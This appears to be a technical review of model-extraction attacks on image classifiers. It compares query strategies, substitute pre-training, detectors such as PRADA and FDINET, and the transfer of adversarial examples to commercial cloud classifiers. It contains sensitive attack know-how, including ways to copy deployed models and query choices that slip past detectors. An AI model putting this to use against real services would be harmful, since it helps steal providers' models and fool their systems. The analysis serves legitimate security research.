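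The 0.1% in the table also leaves out a realistic kind of client, a car that photographs each road sign many times as it approaches. The distances between its queries are small within each series of photographs and large between series. Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 series of 30 photographs. At δ = 0.94, the threshold needed to catch the large-step attack, these innocent queries set off many false alarms, so the provider of a car's sign recogniser would have to either miss that attack or flag ordinary drivers. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting, and that each provider must choose δ for its own customers.

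Juuti and colleagues also estimate that an attacker who knows how PRADA works can avoid it by making roughly 300% to 1,000% more queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) criticises PRADA for measuring distance between raw pixels and for considering only the overall distribution of those distances.

### Detectors that use the target's features

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023), a newer detector, compares images by the features the target computes internally instead of by their pixels. For each class, it uses training images that the target classifies with high confidence as reference points. It measures how far a query's features lie from the reference images' features, and trains a second classifier to recognise suspicious patterns in these distances. The provider can do this because it has the training data and access to the target's internal features.

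Yao and colleagues tested six attacks on four image datasets and report that 50 queries are enough for their detector to raise an alarm on traffic signs, with an average confidence of 96.08%. They also report more than 91% accuracy at recognising clients working together, whereas PRADA examines each client separately. They classify PRADA as handling queries made by perturbing images, but not natural images from other sources or images from a generator. Their own detector is meant to handle all three.

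The 50 queries aren't directly comparable to PRADA's 430 or 440 on the same dataset, because PRADA's counts start with 430 natural seeds, which a detector of unnatural features should not flag. The two methods may also respond differently to λ. A large step escaped PRADA on traffic signs because its distances looked ordinary, but it probably also changes the target's internal features more, which should make it easier for a detector like FDINET to catch. A very small step might be caught by PRADA but missed by such a detector, since it produces a spike in the distances while leaving the features close to those of the natural seed.

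## Comparison with other query sources at equal query counts

An image perturbed with FGSM or projected gradient descent uses one query, like any other image, so an attacker should perturb images this way only if the target's labels for them improve the substitute more than labels for other images would. The alternatives include unaltered photographs, photographs with random changes, public images of unrelated things, and images from a generative model.

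### What has to stay the same

A comparison at equal query counts is fair only if the target, the kind of answer it returns, the seeds, and the substitutes' architecture and pre-training are the same. *Pre-training* is training the substitute on another task before the attack, usually classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection.

Differences in pre-training can easily hide the effect of the queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports attacks on three CIFAR-10 targets that returned only labels. With 1,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images as queries, SimpleNet, a small network trained from scratch, reached 51.0% fidelity to one of these targets, while a pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 82.5%. Fidelity also depends on whether the target returns labels or probabilities. The paper cites earlier results in which ActiveThief, a method that selects public images, reached 64.2% fidelity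 on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 labels and 77.3% with 10,000 sets of probabilities.

Oliynyk and colleagues consider two attacks comparable only if both attackers have the same knowledge. They sort attacks into 24 groups by four kinds of data, three kinds of answer, and whether the substitute shares the target's architecture. The largest group contains at most 11 of their 47 papers, and a quarter of the groups are empty. The grouping leaves out pre-training because only 18 of the 47 papers report whether the substitute was pre-trained.

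It is hard to judge a query-efficient attack without knowing whether its substitute model was pre-trained. Pengcheng, Yi and Zhang (2018) combined perturbed images with active learning and, according to *Attackers Can Do Better*, reached 77.5% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 1,600 queries. That would be impressive for a substitute trained from scratch, since SimpleNet reached only 73.6% with 5,000 ordinary images, but poor for a pre-trained one, since ResNet-18 did better with 1,000.

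### Natural images on four commercial classifiers

Yu and colleagues compared perturbed with unperturbed images as queries to four classifiers from three companies. They trained two of the classifiers themselves by uploading images of traffic signs and flowers to Microsoft's service. They could only query the other two, Clarifai's filter for offensive pictures and Face++'s emotion recogniser. The table gives the accuracy of the substitutes in percent, with the target's accuracy in brackets.

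| Target | Queries | Random images | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | FeatureFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (77.93) | 430 | 10.21 | 10.49 | 12.10 | 15.96 |
| | 1,290 | 45.30 | 59.91 | 61.25 | 66.91 |
| | 2,150 | 70.03 | 72.20 | 74.94 | 76.05 |
| Flowers (90.69) | 510 | 26.27 | 27.84 | 29.41 | 31.86 |
| | 1,530 | 64.02 | 68.14 | 69.22 | 72.35 |
| | 2,550 | 79.22 | 83.24 | 89.20 | 88.14 |
| Offensive pictures (92.10) | 500 | 65.10 | 66.20 | 71.50 | 76.20 |
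| | 1,000 | 72.30 | 74.90 | 85.10 | 87.10 |
| | 1,500 | 76.10 | 78.50 | 89.70 | 91.60 |
| Emotions (72.10) | 680 | 26.10 | 30.19 | 42.08 | 44.00 |
| | 1,360 | 43.14 | 50.19 | 67.23 | 65.33 |
| | 2,000 | 58.10 | 62.00 | 71.19 | 70.76 |

In each round, their algorithm takes a fresh batch of natural images, changes each one until the substitute misclassifies it, and sends the target only the changed versions. The attacker therefore needs as many natural images as queries. For Clarifai, the researchers collected 1,500 pictures, which equals their largest query budget for that target. The experiment therefore tests whether an attacker who already has plenty of images should perturb them before sending them, not whether perturbed copies can replace natural images, as Papernot's method attempts with a hundred seeds.

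PGD beat random images in all twelve rows. For all four targets, its lead was largest at the middle budget, reaching 14.6 points with 1,290 traffic-sign queries. Every substitute was poor when there were very few queries, and random images began to catch up when there were many. At the largest budgets, PGD led random images by 2.2 to 4.0 points, while Carlini–Wagner led them by 4.9 to 13.6. Yu and colleagues say that the advantage of adversarial queries shrinks as the number of queries grows, but this is only partly true of their other methods. Carlini–Wagner's lead grew from 3.1 to 5.2 to 10.0 points on flowers, and from 6.4 to 12.8 to 13.6 on offensive pictures.

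FeatureFool is their own method. It changes an image so that the substitute's internal description of it resembles that of an image from another class. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and g a *guide image* from the other class. Let φ(x) stand for the values that one of the substitute's inner layers computes for x. FeatureFool then minimises

d(x′, x) + w · max( D(φ(x′), φ(g)) − D(φ(x′), φ(x)) + M, 0 )

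Here d measures how much the picture has changed, D measures the distance between two internal descriptions, and w sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty is zero once x′ is closer to the guide than to the original by at least the margin M. For example, if M is 1 and x′ starts at a distance of 5 from the guide and 3 from the original, the penalty is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. If further changes bring those distances to 3 and 4, the penalty falls to zero and only the size of the change still counts. FeatureFool beat Carlini–Wagner in nine of the twelve rows, by up to 5.7 points, and never trailed it by more than 1.9 points.

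An older feature-based method, which moves an image's internal features toward those of a guide image while limiting the change to each pixel, did about as well as PGD at the largest query counts but was 10.7 points behind it with 1,290 traffic-sign queries. The use of internal features alone therefore doesn't explain FeatureFool's results.

The table has no error ranges, which matters most for PGD's small leads. Three of the four test sets contain about 1,000 images, so a lead of 2.4 points on offensive pictures comes from 24 images. The paper also gives two pairs of results for what appears to be the same FeatureFool attack on traffic signs, with the same network and budgets: 66.91% and 76.05%, as in the table, and 62.75% and 74.25%. The differences of 4.2 and 1.8 points are about as large as most of PGD's leads. Still, PGD would be unlikely to lead in all twelve rows by chance, even if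 the three budgets for each target are stages of a single attack.

The random-image baseline may be unstable. Yu and colleagues repeated the flower attack on a Google classifier, again with 2,550 queries and a pre-trained ResNet50. FeatureFool reached 88.14%, the same as against Microsoft, but random images reached only 60.10%, compared with 79.22% against Microsoft. Perturbed images therefore led unperturbed ones by 28 points on Google and 9 on Microsoft, although both targets were trained on the same flower images and were about equally accurate.

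All these substitutes were pre-trained, and the results are accuracies. Since the emotion recogniser is wrong on 28% of the test images, a substitute's fidelity to it could be up to 28 points higher or lower than its accuracy. The paper dates from February 2020, so its percentages are weak evidence about the vendors' current models.

Yu and colleagues also ran Jacobian-based augmentation. On flowers it reached 81.76% accuracy with 2,550 queries, between random images and PGD. If it started from a small seed set, as it normally does, it did slightly better than random natural images while needing far fewer natural images. FeatureFool reached 81.76% with 2,000 queries, and it was ahead at every budget on offensive pictures and emotions.

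Query sources can also differ in their risk of detection at the same query count. Yu and colleagues tested PRADA, a detector that looks for unnatural distances between queries, on the flower target. It detected PGD after 110 queries at all three thresholds they tried. It detected Carlini–Wagner after 340 queries at the two stricter thresholds and missed it at the loosest. An attacker facing such a monitor would lose PGD's small advantage over random images almost at once, because random images are unperturbed photographs like those honest clients send.

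### Changes that ignore the gradient

An attacker with few images can also make new ones without using the substitute model. Juuti and colleagues tried random colour shifts, which raise or lower the brightness of a grey image by λ and shift each of a colour image's three channels by the same amount in every pixel. Each old image yields three new ones per round, as in the random-target attacks. The table compares the results, in percent, with those from the seeds alone and from two gradient methods. All rows except the first use about 100,000 queries.

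| Queries | Digits: fidelity | Digits: targeted | Signs: fidelity | Signs: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 82.9 | 6.5 | 32.0 | 16.9 |
| Colour shifts | 88.9 | 6.4 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| Papernot's attack, original settings | 95.1 | 10.6 | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| I-FGSM, random target, λ = 64/255 | 97.9 | 39.3 | 47.6 | 84.8 |

On digits, colour shifts gave lower fidelity and lower targeted transferability than both gradient methods. They raised fidelity by 6 points over the seeds alone, but targeted transferability did not change after more than 100,000 extra queries. On traffic signs, colour shifts gave the highest fidelity, 15 points above the random-target attack, but less than a third of its targeted transferability.

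The random-target attack in the table used a larger step than the colour shifts, whose λ was 25.5/255. The ranking on signs is the same when both use the smaller step. The exact transferability of the colour-shift substitute is less certain, because another table in the same paper implies 9.5% rather than 27.5% for apparently the same attack on signs. Both figures are far below those of the random-target attack.

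Juuti and colleagues suggest that colour shifts help on signs because the photographs differ greatly in contrast, so random colour changes may make the attacker's few images more like the target's training images. This makes sense because a colour-shifted sign still looks like a plausible photograph taken in slightly different light, whereas a gradient-sign step adds a pattern that no camera would produce.

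Repeated queries may explain why the shifts did so badly on digits. If each shift raises or lowers the brightness of a whole grey image by a fixed amount, five rounds can produce only 11 brightness levels, from five steps darker to five steps lighter. Clipping adds a few more variants, but the attack makes 1,024 versions of each digit, so nearly all would be repeats. Colour images have three channels that can shift separately, so four rounds allow up to 189 combinations before clipping, compared with 256 versions of each sign. Juuti and colleagues did not count duplicates, so this is a guess, but if it is right, the digit experiment was a weak test of gradient-free changes in general.

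Another gradient-free option is to find more natural images. When Juuti and colleagues raised the number of natural images per class from 5 to 50, with no synthetic queries at all, fidelity rose by 23 points to 93% on digits and by 29 points to 47% on signs. Fifty images per class is 500 digits or 2,150 signs. So 2,150 natural sign photographs gave about the same fidelity as 430 photographs plus some 110,000 gradient queries at the larger step. The comparison comes out differently for targeted transferability, which reached only 25% with the natural signs, compared with 84.8% for the random-target attack. (The two figures come from slightly different scoring attacks, but on digits the choice between those attacks changed targeted transferability by only about 5 points.)

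The 2018 paper *Stochastic Substitute Training* uses noisy versions of images to train its substitutes, but it describes its setting as grey-box, meaning the attacker has partial knowledge of the system. Its results therefore don't show how random noise compares with gradient steps when the target reveals only labels. Oliynyk and colleagues mention a pure-noise attack that works on MNIST classifiers but not on CIFAR-10 ones, which fits Papernot and colleagues' failure with random pixels.

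### Selecting public images

Most attackers can download millions of photographs, even if few show what the target was built to recognise. Knockoff Nets (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) queries the target with these unrelated images and uses reinforcement learning to choose the ones that help the substitute most. ActiveThief (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) also starts from unrelated public images but chooses among them by active learning. InverseNet (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tries to reconstruct training data from the target's answers, so that the queries are closer to the original images. Army of Thieves (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) uses several substitutes together to select queries.

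*Attackers Can Do Better* collects published results on CIFAR-10 that allow comparisons at two query budgets. With 10,000 labels, fidelity was 64.2% for ActiveThief and 75.4% for InverseNet. With 10,000 sets of probabilities, it was 77.3% and 77.8%, so InverseNet had a large advantage only with label-only access. With 30,000 labels, ActiveThief reached 78.4% and Army of Thieves 84.1%. The targets came from different papers and may have differed in difficulty, so these gaps are less reliable than those within a single experiment.

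None of these figures has a matching result for a gradient-based attack on the same target. The closest available results are from Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, whose two gradient-based attacks on a CIFAR-10 target reached about 35% fidelity with 50,000 labels. ActiveThief reached 64.2% with a fifth as many queries. Differences in the targets or in pre-training may explain part of this gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

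Unrelated images work less well than images from a related domain. Yu and colleagues report that, with 1,530 queries on flowers, FeatureFool beat a Copycat-type attack, which queries with large numbers of unlabelled photographs, by up to 27.8 points. It beat randomly chosen images from a related domain by 8.3 points at the same budget. If both gaps were measured from the same FeatureFool result, about 19.5 of the 27.8 points come from using related images and 8.3 from perturbing them. Yu and colleagues attribute the weaker performance of unrelated images to the target's noisy labels for them.

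### Generated images

Attackers without any images can use a neural network to generate them. In most such attacks, the attacker trains the generator during the attack, which Oliynyk and colleagues note usually takes millions of queries. Among the CIFAR-10 results collected in *Attackers Can Do Better*, the most common query count is 20 million. Few of these attacks can be compared with gradient queries at equal counts. One of the exceptions reached 70.3% accuracy with 100,000 queries, but its target model returned probabilities and was only 81.7% accurate.

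*Attackers Can Do Better* avoids this problem by using Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. The attacker enters prompts such as "deer photo" or the names of about thirty kinds of bird, and the target labels the resulting images. The following table shows the percentage fidelity achieved with these images and with two sets of real ones. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but is harder to classify. The target is a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, which has 93.6% accuracy and returns only labels. The substitute is a pre-trained ResNet-18, and the queries are drawn at random from each set.

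| Source of queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5 | 88.5 | 91.0 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| CINIC-10 | 71.5 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| Generated images | 66.3 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 76.2 | 77.3 |

The generated images worked well with few queries. A method that selects some of them and adds slightly perturbed copies reached 74.2% fidelity with 5,000 queries, more than earlier attacks had achieved with about 8,000 unrelated natural images. The generated images were still slightly ahead of those attacks between 10,000 and 20,000 queries, but fell behind above 20,000, with 78.8% compared with up to 84.1% for selected public images. Further queries brought little improvement, probably because the generated images are too simple. Substitutes trained on 45,000 of them agreed with their targets on 91% to 98% of other generated images but only 74% to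 79% of real ones, so an attacker who tested a substitute on generated images would greatly overestimate its fidelity.

This attack is only loosely data-free, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge number of real images. Oliynyk and colleagues make the same point about pre-trained generators in general. But such a model is freely available, so it is a realistic alternative to gradient queries, which also need few or no images beyond the seeds.

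Pre-training does not fully explain why generated images work well either. SimpleNet substitutes trained from scratch with 45,000 generated images reached 51.0% to 68.4% fidelity, depending on the target. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues obtained only 35% with 50,000 gradient-based queries and knowledge of the target's architecture. The two experiments used different targets, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

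### Perturbing or selecting at the same budget

*Attackers Can Do Better* also directly compares perturbation with selection, using the generated images as a common pool. The selection method is the best one that Pal and colleagues found for ActiveThief on images. It uses DeepFool to find the images closest to the substitute's decision boundary, then picks a subset that is spread well apart to avoid redundant queries. The attacker sends these images unaltered and uses the gradient only to rank them.

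The perturbation method sends an initial set of unaltered images, then equal numbers of randomly chosen images and their DeepFool versions. A combined method uses a selection method instead of random choice to pick the images, then sends them with their DeepFool versions in the same way. The table shows fidelity with random choice alone, averaged over the three targets, and the change from it in percentage points with each method.

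| Queries | Random choice | Selection | DeepFool perturbation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66.4% | +0.4 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| 5,000 | 70.7% | +0.3 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| 10,000 | 72.3% | +4.5 | −0.4 | +2.5 |
| 20,000 | 73.9% | +2.8 | +0.7 | +1.8 |
| 45,000 | 76.7% | – | +0.1 | +0.8 |

(Selection has no entry at 45,000 because that is the whole pool.)

Selection clearly helped at 10,000 queries, where it gained 3.3 to 5.2 points on every target. Perturbation made no reliable difference, and combining the two was worse than selection alone at every budget where both have a result. Small differences in the table mean little, because chance can evidently shift a result by about three points. Against the pre-trained target, for instance, fidelity with random choice fell from 72.1% to 69.2% when the budget rose from 5,000 to 20,000 queries.

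However, the perturbation attack used only about half as many images from the pool. With 20,000 queries, roughly 10,000 of them DeepFool versions, it reached 74.6%, whereas 10,000 unaltered images alone gave 72.3%. With 45,000 queries it reached 76.8%, compared with 73.9% for 20,000 unaltered images. The perturbed copies therefore improved the results, and at the larger budgets each helped about as much as a new image. They are useful mainly when images are scarce.

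The test may underrate FGSM and PGD because it used DeepFool, which makes very small changes. The paper uses this method because Pengcheng and colleagues had found it the most promising of several for making queries. Yu and colleagues found that PGD did help pre-trained substitutes, though less than Carlini–Wagner did. Their experiment used different images and targets, and its budgets were below 3,000 queries, compared with up to 45,000 here. The larger budgets can't explain why DeepFool perturbation failed to help, because it did worst at the smallest ones.

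### What matters more than the choice of query

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, other factors mostly have larger effects than any gain from selecting or perturbing queries. Against the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, replacing SimpleNet with a pre-trained ResNet-18 raised fidelity by 31 points at 1,000 queries and by 10 at 10,000. This changes both the architecture and the pre-training. A pre-trained ResNet-34 did slightly worse than the ResNet-18 at both budgets, so a bigger network is not always better. Replacing CINIC-10 images with CIFAR-10 ones added 6 points at 10,000 queries and 11 at 1,000, while replacing generated images with CINIC-10 ones added 11 points at 10,000 queries and 5 at 1,000.

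The paper's optimised attacks gained much less when the attacker had good images. Compared with random choice, they raised fidelity by at most 1.7 points with CIFAR-10 images and 1.3 points with CINIC-10 images. With CIFAR-10 images, the gain had disappeared at 45,000 queries. Good images probably already cover most of what the test set measures, so choosing queries cleverly adds little.

It also matters how relevant the pre-training is to the target's task. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the best substitute for the emotion recogniser was VGGFace, a network pre-trained to tell 2,622 people apart. AlexNet, the simplest pre-trained network they tried, was the worst choice for all four targets.

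How the target was trained also affects how easy it is to copy. With 45,000 generated images, SimpleNet substitutes reached 68.3% fidelity to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch but only 51.0% to the pre-trained one. An attacker rarely knows how the target was trained, and cannot correct for the effect of that training by choosing different queries.

For fidelity on photographs, gradient-based queries generated from a few seed images are no longer competitive once the attacker has pre-trained weights and either suitable public images or a good image generator. Perturbing natural images the attacker already has can still help when the query budget is small, as it did on the four commercial classifiers, and Carlini–Wagner or FeatureFool are better choices than PGD for doing so. On digits, 100,000 gradient-based queries from a few seeds already give about 97% fidelity, so other sources have little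 room to improve except by using fewer queries.

Targeted transferability is the main exception. On traffic signs, random-target gradient queries beat both colour shifts and a larger set of natural images by more than 50 points. But those substitutes were trained from scratch, and the comparisons on CIFAR-10 and the commercial services compare query sources only on accuracy or fidelity. It is therefore unclear how much of the lead would remain over an attacker with a pre-trained network and thousands of suitable photographs.

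## Queries, fidelity and the transfer of adversarial examples

Gradient queries can give the best transferability without the best fidelity because fidelity depends on which classes the substitute assigns to ordinary inputs, while transferability depends on how its outputs change when those inputs are perturbed.

### Why an adversarial example transfers

FGSM on the substitute moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the substitute's loss. The same image also raises the target's loss if the two models' gradients are similar enough. Let u be the substitute's loss gradient at an input x, and v the target's. The usual measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

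cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the Euclidean length of u. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A short step of length r along u raises the target's loss by about r · ‖v‖ · cos θ. With a cosine of 0.3, the step therefore raises the loss about 30% as much as a step of the same length along the target's own gradient.

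FGSM uses only the signs of u, so its effect on the target's loss L is slightly different:

L(x + ε · sign(u)) ≈ L(x) + ε · Σᵢ sign(uᵢ) · vᵢ

Each pixel where the two signs agree adds to the loss, and each pixel where they differ subtracts from it. Let V be the sum of the absolute entries of v, and a the share of V that lies on pixels where the signs agree. The rise is then

ε · V · (2a − 1)

At a = 1 the attack works as well as FGSM on the target itself, at a = 0.6 it has a fifth of that effect, and at a = 0.5 it has none.

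The two-feature substitute with score 2x₁ − x₂ shows how the cosine and the sign agreement can differ. For an input labelled A, FGSM lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε. The target's loss rises if this change lowers the target's score for A.

| Target's score | Cosine with the substitute | Change in the target's score | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 3x₂ | 0.71 | −4ε | −4ε |
| 3x₁ + x₂ | 0.71 | −2ε | −4ε |
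| x₁ + 2x₂ | 0 | +ε | −3ε |

The first two targets have the same cosine, but the sign step has its full effect on one and half that effect on the other. On the last target, the step makes answer A more secure instead of less.

Even weak agreement between the signs of the two models' gradients adds up over many pixels. For a digit with 784 pixels, a target gradient with entries all of size 0.01, and ε = 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.16 if the signs agree on 60% of the pixels. Random changes of the same size have no effect on average and typically shift the loss by only 0.03 either way.

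An adversarial example can fail to transfer even when the gradients are aligned, if the target's boundary is too far away. Suppose the target's score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.3, so that its gradient is parallel to the substitute's. At (0.6, 0.5) the substitute's score is 0.7 and the target's is 1.0, and a step of ε lowers both by 3ε. The substitute's answer changes once ε exceeds 0.23, but the target's changes only above 0.33, so an example built with ε = 0.25 changes the substitute's answer and fails to transfer.

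These first-order estimates assume that the gradients stay the same along the whole step. They become rough for a deep network at the perturbation sizes commonly used on digit images.

### What fidelity leaves undetermined

Two classifiers that label inputs by the signs of x₁ − 3x₂ and 3x₁ + x₂ agree on every input where x₂ = 0, yet the gradients of their scores are perpendicular. If x₂ were a corner pixel that is black in every natural image, a substitute could have 100% fidelity on natural images and still have the wrong gradient for that pixel. Images of handwritten digits have many such pixels, and an adversarial example can change all of them.

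Papernot and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. For each pixel, they counted how often the loss gradients of a substitute and its target had the same sign over the 10,000 MNIST test images. Two sets of random signs matched about half the time at every pixel. The substitute's signs matched the target's more often in the centre of the image, where the digits are, and this agreement grew over successive rounds. When they separated the images by digit, the signs matched on the pixels that matter for that digit.

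They also tested whether the signs were independent, using a chi-square statistic, which grows as the observed matches depart from what independence predicts. The statistic was 596 for random signs and between 61,403 and 88,813 for nine substitutes, so the signs were clearly related. But it is a poor measure of alignment, because the lowest of the nine values came from the substitute whose adversarial examples transferred best, at 75.74%, and the highest came from one with a transfer rate of 61.17%.

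The substitute can learn about a corner pixel from a query that changes it, but not from a natural image. This may be why gradient queries help transferability more than fidelity. It would also explain why colour shifts, which change all pixels together, gave poor targeted transferability on traffic signs.

### When a less accurate substitute transfers as well

The traffic-sign attack by Papernot and colleagues is the best-known case in which transferability did not follow accuracy. They trained three substitutes for six rounds each, two from 1,000 seed images and one from 500. The two with more seed images reached 71.42% accuracy and the other reached 60.12%. At an attack size of 0.3, transferability was between 64.24% and 69.03% for all three, and the least accurate substitute's adversarial examples transferred at least as well as the others'.

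The comparison is better controlled than it appears, because the least accurate substitute has the same listed layers as one of the others. The two differ only in their seeds, and therefore in their query counts, which are 32,000 and 64,000 by the doubling formula. The substitute with half the queries was 11 percentage points less accurate, but its adversarial examples transferred no less well. However, each substitute was run only once, and three data points are too few to support the paper's conclusion that there is "no strong correlation" between the two measures.

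In their digit experiment, by contrast, substitutes with higher final accuracy tended to produce adversarial examples that transferred better. The correlation across nine architectures is 0.88, but most of it comes from architecture. The three substitutes without convolutional layers were poor on both measures, and the one that copied the target's architecture was the best on both. Among the other five, accuracy ranged from 74.67% to 79.19% and transferability from 61.17% to 65.95%, with no sign that the more accurate ones transferred better.

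Training settings can also change transferability with little effect on fidelity. In the digit attack by Juuti and colleagues, searching for better settings more than doubled targeted transferability and raised non-targeted transferability from 56.2% to 77.0%, but increased fidelity by less than one point.

A substitute's accuracy and the transferability of its adversarial examples can move in opposite directions. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for CIFAR-10 on images from Stable Diffusion, using the class names in the prompts as labels, before they sent the target any queries. They saved a copy of the substitute every five epochs, or passes through the training set. Its accuracy rose throughout training, but the share of adversarial examples that fooled the target rose quickly over the first five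 epochs and then gradually fell. They therefore recommend stopping training early if the attacker wants adversarial examples.

### Fidelity and transferability at 2,000 queries

In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared substitute models at a fixed query budget. They first trained each substitute on unlabelled images, then queried the target model with the images whose labels the substitute predicted least confidently. They tried several kinds of unlabelled training. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct an image, while a denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct the original from a corrupted copy. MoCo and SimCLR are contrastive methods, which learn to give similar descriptions to altered versions of the same image and different descriptions to different images.

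The pool for CIFAR-10 was the target's own training set. The pool for STL-10, a similar dataset with larger photographs, was a set of images mostly from other classes. The target was a VGG network and the substitute was a ResNet-50. The table shows fidelity and non-targeted FGSM transferability, both in percent, after 2,000 queries.

| Dataset | Unlabelled training | Fidelity | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.15 |
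|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 41.27 | 18.44 | 58.61 | 88.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoising autoencoder | 45.02 | 16.77 | 50.81 | 86.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo | 76.40 | 43.99 | 82.64 | 89.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 70.19 | 42.69 | 82.70 | 89.66 |
| STL-10 | Autoencoder | 36.80 | 7.77 | 19.98 | 73.78 |
| STL-10 | Denoising autoencoder | 38.22 | 7.91 | 19.19 | 66.68 |
| STL-10 | MoCo | 74.48 | 12.13 | 32.81 | 77.19 |
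| STL-10 | SimCLR | 62.39 | 12.39 | 32.02 | 75.16 |

Large differences in fidelity go with differences in transferability. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive substitutes agreed with the target on test images 25 to 35 percentage points more often than the autoencoder substitutes did, and their adversarial examples transferred 24 to 32 points more often at ε = 0.06. Smaller differences in fidelity are a poor guide to transferability. On STL-10, MoCo beat SimCLR by 12 points in fidelity but by less than one point in transferability at ε = 0.06. On CIFAR-10, the denoising autoencoder was nearly 4 points ahead of the plain one in fidelity but 8 points behind in transferability.

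Zhao and colleagues also reproduced five earlier attacks at the same budget, including Papernot's augmentation and FeatureFool. Their own SimCLR version transferred best at every attack size they tried, and they claim a 26% margin over the others. All the attacks used the same substitute architecture, but training on the whole pool is part of the new method, so the margin does not show that its queries were better chosen.

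### Labels or probabilities

Probabilities improve transferability more than they improve fidelity. When Juuti and colleagues trained substitutes on natural images alone, probabilities raised fidelity by at most 3 points. With 50 digits per class, non-targeted transferability rose from 48% to 65%, and targeted transferability from 16% to 20%. On traffic signs, targeted transferability rose from 25% to 35%. Non-targeted transferability on signs was above 90% with or without probabilities, so it had little room to rise.

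Probabilities probably help because they contain information about gradients. If the target's probability for a class is 0.90 at one image and 0.70 at a nearby one, the substitute can be trained to match how fast the output falls between them. With labels alone, both images get the same label, which gives no information about the slope. This requires enough images to compare, and with only five digits per class, non-targeted transferability was 20% whether the target returned probabilities or labels.

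Shi and colleagues found a larger effect on CIFAR-10 with 150,000 queries, but only in some tests. They scored each substitute with FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (also called I-FGSM), at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Scoring attack | Non-targeted: labels | Non-targeted: probabilities | Targeted: labels | Targeted: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.54% | 63.95% | 15.78% | 17.27% |
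| I-FGSM | 70.79% | 98.68% | 70.72% | 88.71% |
| PGD | 66.78% | 98.63% | 66.87% | 85.85% |

Returning probabilities instead of only labels raised non-targeted success by about 30 points with either iterated attack but by only 0.4 points with FGSM, so scoring with FGSM alone would have suggested that the type of answer doesn't matter. The label-only results are also odd, because targeted attacks are normally much harder than non-targeted ones, yet both succeeded equally often under each iterated attack. The paper doesn't explain this.

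### More queries

The attacks on Amazon and Google's services show how transferability changes with the query count. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST to each service and received classifiers with about 92% accuracy. They attacked each classifier using only its returned labels, starting from 100 seeds and training two kinds of substitute, a deep network and a logistic regression. They had sent 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Another six-round run used the reversing step and sampled 400 images in each of the last three rounds, which cut the total to 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries. The table gives the percentage of FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 that the target misclassified.

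| Queries | Amazon: deep network | Amazon: logistic regression | Google: deep network | Google: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

For the deep-network substitute of Amazon's model, eight times as many queries raised transferability by 9.3 points, and the refined attack achieved 8.2 of those points with 2,000 queries. The logistic-regression substitute gained almost nothing after 800 queries. Amazon's documentation says that its model was also a logistic regression, so this substitute was already the right type of model, and the deep network needed more queries to reach similar transferability.

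The refinements did not always help. Against Google, whose method Papernot and colleagues could not identify, transferability with the refinements was higher than at 6,400 queries for the logistic regression but 5.6 percentage points lower for the deep network.

The substitutes behind these high figures may have been poor copies. The paper doesn't report their fidelity, but in a laboratory test against another logistic-regression target, a logistic-regression substitute trained for nine rounds without the refinements agreed with the target on only 72.00% of test digits. Logistic-regression substitutes had stopped improving after three rounds. If Amazon's model behaved similarly, the 800 queries that were enough to fool it would not have produced a working classifier.

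Harder targets need more queries, but the query count alone is a poor predictor of an attack's success. Juuti and colleagues reached 48% non-targeted transferability with 500 natural digit images, when the target returned only labels and they chose the training settings by search. Papernot's attack, with its original settings and 100 seed images, used 102,400 queries and reached 40.6% when transferability was measured with the same adversarial attack. Better training and more natural images made up for using about 200 times fewer queries.

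Shi and colleagues report the steepest gain from extra queries. When they raised the query budget on CIFAR-10 from 10,000 to 200,000, accuracy rose from 84.22% to 87.8%, and non-targeted I-FGSM success rose from 68.79% to 99.32%. Taken at face value, accuracy had almost levelled off at 10,000 queries while transferability could still rise by about 30 points, so someone seeking transferable adversarial examples would have a reason to keep querying long after someone seeking only an accurate copy of the model should stop.

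The paper's other results cast doubt on this reading. At 150,000 queries, the same attack succeeded 70.79% of the time with labels and 98.68% with probabilities. If the success curve came from labels, it would have had to jump by 28.5 points over the last 50,000 queries. The accuracy curve would be strange if it came from probabilities, because substitutes trained on them had already reached 88.8% with 5,000 queries. The accuracy curve therefore seems to come from labels alone, and the end of the success curve from probabilities. With labels alone, success may have risen by only about 2 points between 10,000 and 150,000 queries.

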